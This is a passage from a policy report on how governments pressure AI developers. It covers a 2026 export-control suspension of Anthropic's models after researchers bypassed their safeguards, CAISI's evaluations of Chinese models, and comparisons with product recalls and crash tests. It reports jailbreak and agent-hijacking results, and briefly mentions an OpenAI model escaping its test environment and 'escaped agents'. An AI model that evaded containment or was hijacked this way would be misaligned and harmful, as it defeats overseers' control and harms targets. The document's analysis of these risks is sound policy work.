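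An early, unsigned draft of the order would have made the process mandatory, and officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the planned order in the spring, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A draft from May gave the government 90 days of access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called the change to 30 days a "game changer". Developers could now fit the government's tests around their other preparations and still launch on time, he wrote in a post quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

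Section 3 of the order ends with a statement that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models, but the statement does not apply to the rest of the order. Another clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department already had the power to require export licences.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a universal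 jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way round the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials that week, a source told Reuters (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, The Straits Times). *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traced the whole episode to a phone call from Jassy.

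At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, ordering it not to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Americans could still legally use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

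No government test is known to have prompted the restrictions. Government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch, but officials intervened only after hearing of a private company's finding. The evidence for this sequence is uncertain because it comes mostly from Anthropic and anonymous sources. The Amazon report doesn't fully explain the order, because it described a way around Fable's safeguards, yet Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted users.

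### What Anthropic changed before the restrictions ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after a suspension of about 18 days.

The main technical change was a new classifier, or filter, that Anthropic trained to catch the technique in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it catches the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests from programmers than before.

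Anthropic made this repair even though it considered the original bypass minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, produced the same exploit code. If that is right, the shutdown did little to hinder attackers, who could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or China's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but its claim is specific enough that anyone with the report can check it.

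CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The tests may have helped persuade the Commerce Department to lift the controls. But if the researchers also thought the old safeguards were strong, the new classifier may not have been the deciding factor.

Anthropic's promises may have mattered more. In a letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, report any malicious activity to the government, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick also announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Gokkoyun (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's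 Fable, Mythos AI models*. Licensing authorities give this kind of approval, although the June order had disclaimed licensing.

In terms of the calculation in the first section, the government made it more expensive for Anthropic to leave the bypass open, without convincing the company that its model was more dangerous. If a model earns $10 million a day (an invented figure), an 18-day shutdown costs $180 million in sales. A $5 million repair is then worth making if it lowers the chance of another such shutdown by three percentage points, even if it makes nobody safer.

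### An export licence in place of a release veto

This was the first known US use of export controls in this way, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. A government without a release veto can evidently still stop a model if it has another power over the developer. The order came three days after the launch, but Lutnick could have sent the same letter before it, and a company planning a worldwide release would then have needed a licence first.

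Such a power differs from a veto that a legislature designs for AI. The second column describes a hypothetical, well-drafted statute.

| | Export-control order of June 2026 | Statutory veto |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | No published level of danger | A test of danger written into the law |
| Reasons | None in the letter | Written findings that the developer can answer |
| Appeal | A licence application to the same department | A court or an independent tribunal |
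| Predictability | Developers must guess what will alarm officials | Developers can test a model against the standard before launch |
| Speed | Immediate | Slower, unless the law allows emergency orders |

The lack of an appeal is more serious because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American statute on civilian exports, exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary rules that let companies challenge a federal agency in court. A developer could still argue that an order was unconstitutional, but would find it much harder to argue that the order was unreasonable.

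Export controls are also poorly suited to dangerous models because they depend on who receives a technology and where. The June order let an American criminal use Fable 5 but barred a British engineer at Anthropic from working on it. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation, called the order "not well thought-out" for this reason. A law about dangerous models could have required Anthropic to block the technique within a week without restricting everyone else's access.

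Speed is the best argument for the government's approach. If Fable 5 really could have helped anyone break into a power grid, leaving it available during three weeks of hearings would have been dangerous. But the government could act quickly without issuing an unexplained order. A statute could let officials suspend a model immediately and require them to justify the suspension to a judge within days.

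Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Members of Congress have introduced bills that would replace improvised stops with a set procedure. But a statute can still be unpredictable if it is vague, and Governor Hochul objected that New York's proposed release ban was too vague.

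### The pyramid of sanctions

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, gives the best-known account of how persuasion and punishment work together. It presents a regulator's options as a pyramid. Officials start with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases should end. If a company does not respond, they send a warning, then seek a fine, then prosecute. At the narrow peak, they can suspend or revoke the company's licence to operate. When the company starts to cooperate, they return to milder measures.

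They would start gently because many companies want to comply, and a regulator that begins by punishing them will lose their goodwill. They would keep a severe sanction in reserve because some companies will comply only if refusing would leave them worse off. Persuasion works on these companies because both sides know that sanctions will follow if it fails.

Intermediate penalties make the most severe one credible. A regulator that can only shut a company down will hardly ever do it, because closure is absurdly harsh for most offences and also hurts customers and employees. Companies know this, so they can safely ignore small complaints. A $1 million fine followed by a $10 million one is a more credible threat because officials might impose it.

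Responsive regulation needs a regulator and a company that deal with each other repeatedly. If a developer saves $20 million by ignoring a finding, but officials then impose stricter checks that cost it $5 million on each later model, it will have lost money overall by the fifth of those models. A company that never expects to deal with the regulator again doesn't have this reason to cooperate. The regulator must also be able to detect whether the company has done what it promised, and each escalation must be proportionate to the offence.

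Frontier AI meets the first of these conditions well, because only a few companies develop it and they release new models every few months. Detection was much weaker in June, when officials learned of the bypass from Amazon.

The government's enforcement showed almost no proportion. The June order on testing carried no penalties, and the government's next step was to ban every foreign user, without first issuing a warning, setting a deadline for repair or imposing a fine. According to Anthropic, officials had given it only verbal evidence of the problem by the time it had to shut the models down. The EU's powers, which range from written questions to withdrawal of a model, are closer to the graduated enforcement Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, although the EU has so far kept to the milder ones.

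The Commerce Department handled the easing of the controls better than their introduction. It restored trusted organisations' access to Mythos 5 before lifting the restrictions on Fable 5, and it ended the controls after Anthropic had completed its repair and made its promises.

### The shadow of hierarchy

Ayres and Braithwaite were mainly interested in how a regulator treats a particular company. Political scientists have studied how the prospect of legislation affects what companies agree to among themselves. Fritz Scharpf described negotiations in the "shadow of hierarchy", where the parties know that the state can impose a solution if they fail to reach one. Even if the state never imposes that solution, it affects what they stand to lose by not agreeing.

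Adrienne Héritier and Dirk Lehmkuhl applied the idea to industry self-regulation in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (2008). A company that expects a strict law has a reason to adopt voluntary rules good enough to make the law unnecessary, but one that expects no law has little reason to promise anything expensive. They concluded that self-regulation is weak when the threat of legislation is weak.

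Suppose, for example, a mandatory testing law would cost a developer $100 million, and the developer could prevent it by spending $30 million on adequate voluntary testing. The developer will do the testing if it thinks the law has more than a 30% chance of passing. If it thinks the chance is 5%, it will spend at most $5 million, which may cover a public pledge and a few meetings.

### Cooperation before and after June

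Developers were already cooperating before the government used export controls, so the shutdown cannot have caused that cooperation. Five of them already had testing agreements with CAISI. By the end of June, Anthropic had been working with officials on the approach in Trump's order for ten weeks, since April.

An earlier threat might have led companies to sign testing agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs while Biden's reporting duty was in force. The other three companies signed in May 2026, the same spring that officials were discussing a possibly mandatory scheme with leading developers. The dates are consistent with this theory, but also with companies finding the tests useful, as OpenAI did when CAISI discovered two flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

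There is stronger evidence that the threat affected what happened next. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its models and safeguards, a large amount of computing power for government research, and staff to work beside the government's testers. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks. Anthropic said these commitments combined existing work and new proposals, so the shutdown did not cause all of them.

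After talks with the government, OpenAI also held back the wider release of GPT-5.6 and gave the model only to vetted partners, The Indian Express reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive testing but said he did not like the government choosing the customers. OpenAI had received no publicly known export-control order. Its decision is the closest thing in this record to a developer delaying a release because officials wanted it to, though The Indian Express did not report what the officials said or whether a test had worried them.

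Cooperation began with testing, and the threat seems to have extended it to release decisions. By late July, it was no longer clear that the framework would be voluntary in practice (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*).

### The secret framework and the public accord

The agencies finished the framework by their August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still confidential in September, and that neither the government nor the developers had to publish a review's results or even reveal that a review had taken place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group,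 asked the White House to release the framework.

Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". The public cannot tell whether officials asked for changes to Astra or whether OpenAI made any.

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, who prefers that term to "artificial intelligence". They agreed that each company should have:

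- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also names no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. None of its four measures involves showing a model to the government. A company could hire a lenient auditor, let its board read the report and still fully comply with the accord.

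This is roughly what Héritier and Lehmkuhl's work would predict for companies that face little prospect of a federal law. Two of the measures also require less change from some signatories than they seem to, because Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor from 2028 and California already requires them to publish how they manage catastrophic risk.

Some evidence counts against this reading. Days before the signing, OpenAI halted training and testing of its most advanced models after one of them got out of its test environment, and it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. OpenAI cited its own safety requirements as the reason for withholding Astra, and nobody has reported a government order behind either decision. Both decisions probably cost far more than anything in the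 accord. A company that has just had an embarrassing incident may act without a threat from the state, though OpenAI also had investigations and possible lawsuits to consider.

### A president who opposes regulation

Trump has considerably weakened the threat of legislation. At the signing he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and argued that the United States could not slow down because China would overtake it. He had already called off signing an earlier version of the June order because he did not want to hold back innovation. He called the accord "morally binding", which implies no legal obligation.

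One reply is that developers watch what a government does as well as what its president says. The administration had disclaimed licensing in writing, and ten days later it required a licence. After that, no developer could treat the president's dislike of regulation as a guarantee against it. The accord says its measures might later become law, and Jay Clayton's task force is considering mandatory incident reporting.

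But the remaining threat is narrow. Officials used export controls over a hacking risk that a powerful company had brought to their attention. They have taken no comparable action against developers that have poor safeguards against biological misuse or that test their models carelessly. Such developers may reasonably conclude that they have little to fear unless someone with access to the White House complains.

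Other critics worry about favouritism. Before the shutdown Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that a government role in choosing early users could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was one of these, because the Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. There is no public evidence that this dispute led to the June order, and Reuters reported that the dispute had begun to ease in parts of the government. However, Lutnick gave no reasons for the order, which makes suspicion of a link difficult to dispel.

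### What developers may stop disclosing

An unpredictable threat of suspension can also make developers less open. In June, Anthropic's two newest models were suspended within days of officials receiving a report of a minor weakness. Another developer might decide not to write down its own findings, or to choose partners who will not report them to the White House.

Suppose a developer finds a bypass in its own model, and a shutdown would cost it $180 million. It believes that telling officials carries a 10% chance of a shutdown, an expected loss of $18 million. If it repairs the flaw quietly, there is a 3% chance that an outsider will report it first and trigger the shutdown, an expected loss of $5.4 million. A developer that cares only about money will keep quiet. Officials could reverse this incentive by giving developers that come forward a deadline for repair, and shutting down only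 those that miss it. If that cut the chance of a shutdown after telling officials to 1%, the expected loss would fall to $1.8 million, less than the $5.4 million from keeping quiet.

The public record since June gives some reason to doubt that developers have stopped sharing what they find. Anthropic promised to share more findings with officials and invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a new reporting programme. OpenAI submitted Astra for review. Amazon's report also showed developers that they do not control all the evidence, so a flaw they conceal may still become public. But the public record would not include tests a company decided not to run or results it never wrote down.

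As a remedy, Anthropic proposes a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the June bypass would have scored low on the first measure because other models could do the same. If officials also used the agreed scale, developers could predict which findings would lead to a phone call and which to a shutdown. Outsiders cannot know whether officials use it as long as the government's own framework is secret.

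## Public warnings: the Peloton treadmill and DeepSeek

Officials who cannot order a firm to act can still tell the public what is wrong with its product. In 2021, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) warned the public about a treadmill made by the exercise company Peloton, and Peloton recalled it 18 days later. CAISI has published critical reports on Chinese AI models since September 2025, with much less visible effect.

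### The Tread+ recall

Peloton sold about 125,000 Tread+ treadmills between September 2018 and April 2021. The rear of the machine could pull in a child, a pet or an adult. Peloton received the first reports of this in December 2018 but did not immediately tell CPSC, although the law required it to. By the time it did, it had more than 150 reports, including one of a child's death, according to CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023).

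In March 2021 Peloton made the death public and CPSC announced an investigation. Consumer Reports' *Urgent Safety Warning Issued for Peloton Tread+ Treadmill* reported that the agency urged Peloton to recall the machine, but the company refused. On 17 April CPSC, which had counted 39 incidents, issued a warning without Peloton's agreement. It urged anyone with children at home to stop using the treadmill immediately. It also published a video of the hazard and said that at least one incident had apparently happened while a parent was running, so locking the machine between uses might not be enough.

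Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" and said the treadmill was safe for people who followed the instructions. It complained to NBC Washington's sister station in New York that some of the 39 incidents involved only objects or a pet. Four days after the warning, Consumer Reports dropped the Tread+ from its ratings.

On 5 May the company and the agency jointly announced a recall. Peloton stopped selling the treadmill, offered full refunds and added software that locked the machine after each use. By then it had received 72 reports, including 29 of injuries to children, according to CPSC's *Peloton Recalls Tread+ Treadmills After One Child Died* (2021). CPSC's 2023 penalty announcement lists more reports but only 13 injuries, and CPSC does not explain the difference. In a joint statement published by CPSC (2021), Peloton's chief executive, John Foley, apologised for the company's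 first response to the recall request.

The civil penalty of $19,065,000 came 20 months later, in January 2023. Arnold & Porter's *CPSC’s Civil Penalty Settlement with Peloton Has a Big Number* (2023) divides it into $16.025 million for late reporting, the most the law allowed, and $3.04 million for distributing 38 treadmills after the recall, or $80,000 per machine. Firms agree to most recalls voluntarily, but selling a recalled product is illegal.

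The fine was too small to explain why Peloton agreed to the recall. The recall would have cost about $537 million if every owner had asked for a refund, and the eventual penalty was less than 4% of that. The campaign group Kids In Danger (2023) credits public outcry in *Peloton Fined $19 Million After Child Death from Tread+*. That is plausible, but the warning was not the only pressure on Peloton. CPSC's acting chairman, Robert Adler, described weeks of intense negotiation, and Peloton's lawyers would have known that the agency could try to compel a recall if the talks failed.

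### Why CPSC warned first

A compulsory recall is slow because the Consumer Product Safety Act gives the firm a formal hearing first. CPSC staff have to prove, normally before an administrative law judge, that the product presents a substantial hazard. The firm can then appeal to the commissioners and after that to the courts. The process can take years, and the firm can usually keep selling the product in the meantime. If the hazard is imminent, CPSC can go straight to a federal court, but it still has to persuade a judge.

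CPSC could issue its warning based on the commissioners' own finding that the public needed to know quickly. The warning also protected people in a way a ban on sales could not, because about 125,000 treadmills were already in use. An owner who read the warning could unplug the machine immediately, whatever Peloton decided.

### Section 6(b) and the naming of firms

Section 6(b) of the same act restricts what CPSC may publish about a firm that the public could identify. The agency must normally send the firm a summary of the information at least 15 days before publishing it and let the firm comment. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair. A firm that still objects can ask a court to block publication. When a firm reports a hazard in its own product, CPSC must generally keep the report confidential unless the agency starts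 a case, settles one or gets the firm's consent.

The commissioners can shorten the notice period if they find that public health and safety require it, and they made that finding before the Peloton warning. CPSC still had to include the company's comments, so Peloton's denial appears at the end of the agency's press release.

The main argument for these limits is that a false alarm can ruin an innocent firm. In November 1959 the US health secretary warned that some cranberries might contain a weedkiller that caused cancer in rats. Sales collapsed just before Thanksgiving, although most of the crop turned out to be clean. The legal scholar Ernest Gellhorn argued in *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies* (1973) that such publicity can punish a firm before it has had a hearing, and that a later correction rarely undoes the damage. He wanted agencies to adopt written standards for publicity.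 Nathan Cortez's *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era* (2011) found that firms still had little protection in court, and that an agency's accusations now spread further and stayed online.

Supporters of section 6(b) add that firms will report hazards more readily if the reports stay confidential. Critics answer that people keep using a dangerous product while the agency and the firm argue about wording, and that a firm can get a weaker warning by threatening to sue.

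There were more than 150 Peloton reports over about 28 months, or around five a month, so a full 15-day wait would have meant roughly two or three more incidents. Most would have been minor, but one of the 150 was a death. Peloton's own failure to report caused a much longer delay. Confidentiality can also do more harm than the 15-day wait, since an agency might negotiate for months while owners don't know about the danger.

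The right to comment seems to be the better of the two safeguards. It let Peloton put its case to everyone who read the warning, without causing any delay.

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. The US government could neither compel it to submit a model for testing nor block a release. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the models on its own computers, as Ticong (2025) explains in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

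On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

- Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords.
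- The same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.
- The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks.
- One American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

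Commerce Secretary Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests do not support so broad a claim, because all three foreign models came from one company, DeepSeek. CAISI also tested the models using their downloadable weights, not through DeepSeek's own app, where extra filters might have protected users.

CAISI has since assessed several other Chinese models, including Kimi K3, which it assessed jointly with UK AISI. Anyone can now download the weights of every model in this table.

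| Published | Model and developer | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Most capable Chinese model at its release, but few downloads |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | About eight months behind the leading American models; cheaper than a similar American one on five of seven benchmarks |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release; mixed safeguards |
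| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2; safeguards did not stop it attempting attacks |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Most capable open-weight model for hacking so far |

Some of these findings favoured the Chinese developers. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro generally cheaper than the only comparable American model, reversing its earlier verdict on cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against that model. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to develop a working attack when the task was not framed as openly malicious.

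Section 6(b) does not bind CAISI, and CAISI's DeepSeek announcement contains no reply from the company. The later reports are fairer in this respect because they set CAISI's results beside the developer's own claims. CAISI also reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that it had set the models up correctly.

### Effects on users and developers

Little evidence suggests that the reports reduced the use of Chinese models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and CAISI's first report. In November 2026, after a seven-month investigation with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies were already using Chinese open-weight models widely, and that this use was increasing. The warnings may have slowed the growth and led cautious firms to avoid the models, but nobody has published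 figures that would show this.

Governments did not consistently follow the advice either. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched a model partly funded by a government programme, and its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports this case and describes a continuing argument in Washington over whether to ban or restrict Chinese models. The public record does not link any change in American procurement to CAISI's findings.

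It is also unclear whether DeepSeek fixed anything. CAISI's report on V4 Pro covered capability and cost, so it cannot show whether the newer model was harder to hijack than the ones tested in 2025.

The assessment of Kimi K3 came when it could be most useful, while Moonshot could still withhold the model's weights. Moonshot had put the model online on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July UK AISI and CAISI (2026) reported that K3 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards had not prevented it from attempting offensive operations. Moonshot then released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The release did not quite defy a warning, since the two institutes had also found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the leading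 American models, but they had publicly identified its poor safeguards.

On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reported that the company promised to screen risky requests and reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. CAISI had criticised GLM-5.2's safeguards a month earlier, so its report may have contributed to the delay, but there is no public evidence that it did. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared on 17 September, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues' *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), so it cannot have caused the delay.

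The extra two weeks do not seem to have achieved much. The security firm Irregular later found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks the firm gave it, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

### When a warning moves a firm

A warning is most likely to change a firm's conduct if customers can switch to something else, the warning is specific, people believe the agency, and the firm values its reputation with those people.

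Peloton's customers could easily buy another treadmill or run outside, and after the recall they could get their money back. A business can also replace one AI model with another, but it may have to pay much more. In ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*, Sai Molige of the security company Forescout says Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less to run than their rivals. He thinks price, rather than trust, is attracting American developers. As an invented example, suppose a company spends $1 million a year on an American model and could run a Chinese one for $300,000. A warning will keep it from switching only if it expects the weaker security to cost more than $700,000 a year.

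The House committees describe an earlier warning that failed for this reason. In 2012 the House intelligence committee called equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE a threat to American networks. Small and rural telephone companies kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

CPSC's warning named one model of treadmill and gave specific instructions that any owner could follow. CAISI's figures are just as precise, but Lutnick's advice amounted to avoiding foreign AI. A company that had already built a product on DeepSeek needed to know whether it could solve the hijacking problem by filtering incoming emails or had to replace the model. Some companies may not know that the advice applies to them, because a supplier can adapt a model, rename it and sell it inside another product.

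There were good reasons to believe both agencies. CPSC had a child's death and a video as evidence, and an independent product tester acted on its warning within days. CAISI's measurements have agreed fairly well with other people's. UK AISI agreed that on narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released in February 2026. Estimates for GLM-5.3 differ more. NIST placed it about four months behind the leading American systems, but in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated a larger gap.

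The firms differ most in how much they stood to lose. Peloton sold an expensive machine to families in the country where the agency issued its warning. DeepSeek earns nothing directly when an American company downloads its weights, so it loses no direct revenue if a warning puts that company off. Chinese developers also seem to face little pressure to compete on safety. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine of them and found published safety results for only 31 (3.6%). Only nine of those 31 models had results available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, but they evidently did not think customers would insist on seeing the results.

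A warning about an American developer would probably work better than these reports have. OpenAI and Anthropic have paying subscribers and business customers who could switch to a rival of similar quality, and both companies advertise their safety work. They also know, as Peloton did, that the government has other powers over them.

### Difficulties peculiar to AI

Unlike CPSC's treadmill warning, a public warning about an AI model can help people do harm. An attacker who reads that DeepSeek's agents are easy to hijack learns to target companies that use them, and a criminal looking for a free hacking tool learns that GLM-5.3 is the best available. CAISI reduces the first danger by publishing success rates without the most effective attacks. It can do less about the second because defenders need the same ranking to prepare.

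Weak safeguards can even attract legitimate users. In July 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against OpenAI's escaped agents, ITPro reported. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, explained that the restrictions on leading American models can also block people investigating an attack.

Secrecy makes some warnings hard to assess. The House committees received classified briefings and put part of their findings in a classified annex. A company deciding whether to give up a cheap model can read only the public findings, and may reasonably wonder whether the classified ones would convince it.

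A model may also harm people who never chose to use it. Peloton's customers were protecting their own children, so they had a strong reason to act. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The banks could not have prevented this by refusing to use DeepSeek, and the US government's view that the model was unsafe was unlikely to deter the attacker. A warning was useful to the banks only as a reason to strengthen their defences.

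Finally, a government may warn selectively. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, while the government's reviews of American models under its August framework remain secret. CAISI does publish some scores for American models, but mainly to show how far the Chinese ones lag behind. Lutnick presented the first report as proof that "American AI dominates", which gives foreign readers a reason to discount its safety warning. Working with the British institute on Kimi K3 probably helped CAISI's credibility, because a second government shared responsibility for the result. It would help more if CAISI ran the same hijacking and jailbreak tests on every leading model, as safety agencies do when they crash-test cars, and published all the results on the same day.

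## Car safety: published crash tests and recalls

The United States has tested cars and published the results since 1979, but it doesn't approve a model before the maker sells it. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, carmakers must meet federal safety standards, and they decide for themselves whether a new model does. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests cars already on sale, publishes star ratings and can order recalls. This record helps show whether publishing test results changes what producers make and how much a recall can fix. There is little evidence from AI on either question.

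### Certification by the maker

The U.S. Code bars the sale of a new vehicle unless it complies with the standards and the manufacturer certifies that it does. In November 1971 a maker of tow-truck bodies wrote to NHTSA that there was no record of official approval for the position of his lamps. NHTSA answered that it did not "approve" vehicles, and that complying with the standards was his responsibility.

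NHTSA has checked compliance since 1968, according to its *OVSC Mission*. It buys cars from ordinary dealers, so that it tests what customers get, and pays independent laboratories to test them. If a car appears to fail, the maker can examine it, check how the laboratory calibrated its instruments and question the staff. The agency may then investigate and tell the maker that a recall is warranted. If the maker does not announce one, officials can make an initial finding of noncompliance, hold a public hearing and issue a final decision.

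In Europe, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for US carmakers, calls that system "verify-but-trust" and the American one "trust-but verify". It claims many carmakers find the American system stricter, because NHTSA can test any new car on any dealer's lot. The council has an interest in saying so, but its reasoning is plausible, since a maker that can't choose which car the agency tests has to build all of them with a margin of safety.

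American carmakers still have to meet a legal minimum. Federal standard 208 limits the forces on a dummy's head, chest and thighs in a crash at 30 miles an hour, and a carmaker may not sell a car that exceeds those limits. Most access-only mandates for AI set no such minimum. California's SB 53, for example, lets each developer write the safety plan it must follow.

### Crash-test scores and deaths

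NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program tests cars beyond the legal minimum. It crashes them into a barrier at 35 miles an hour, which involves 36% more energy than a crash at 30. The program has no pass mark, and NHTSA publishes ratings to show buyers how well each car protected its dummies.

Carmakers' results improved quickly. Fewer than 25% of 1979 models met the limits of standard 208 at the higher speed, but more than 60% of cars did by 1986–91. In *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, Kahane (1994) investigated for NHTSA whether the cars had also become safer on the road.

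Kahane could not use ordinary death rates to answer this, because they depend heavily on who drives the car. In the late 1980s the Chevrolet Corvette had 520 deaths a year per million registered cars, and the Volvo 740/760 had 60. The cars' designs are unlikely to explain all of that difference. Kahane therefore studied head-on collisions between two cars in which both drivers wore seat belts and at least one died. Both cars are in the same crash, so how carefully each person drove beforehand hardly affects who survives. He found 396 such collisions between models that NHTSA had tested, and adjusted for the weight of the cars and the age and sex of the drivers.

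In each of 125 collisions, one car had a poor test score for chest protection and the other had an acceptable one. Based only on the cars' weight and the drivers' age and sex, the expected number of deaths was 68.2 in the cars with poor scores and 77.6 in the others. The actual numbers were 80 and 74. Dividing 74/80 by 77.6/68.2 gives 0.81, so drivers of the better-scoring cars had a 19% lower risk of death. Other ways of separating good scores from poor ones gave reductions of about 15% to 25%.

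The risk of death also fell as scores improved. In this table, 100 is the average risk for a belted driver in a head-on collision.

| Model years | Cars with a poor overall test score | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–82 | 49% | 119 |
| 1983–86 | 14% | 95 |
| 1987–91 | 9% | 91 |

Kahane warned that these figures do not prove that the program caused the improvement. Every car was sold in a country with published ratings, so he had no unaffected group for comparison. Standard 208 also came to require automatic protection, such as airbags or belts that fasten themselves. But that rule first applied to 1987 models, after most of the fall in risk, which makes it more likely that the ratings contributed to the early gains, though carmakers may have started preparing for the rule earlier.

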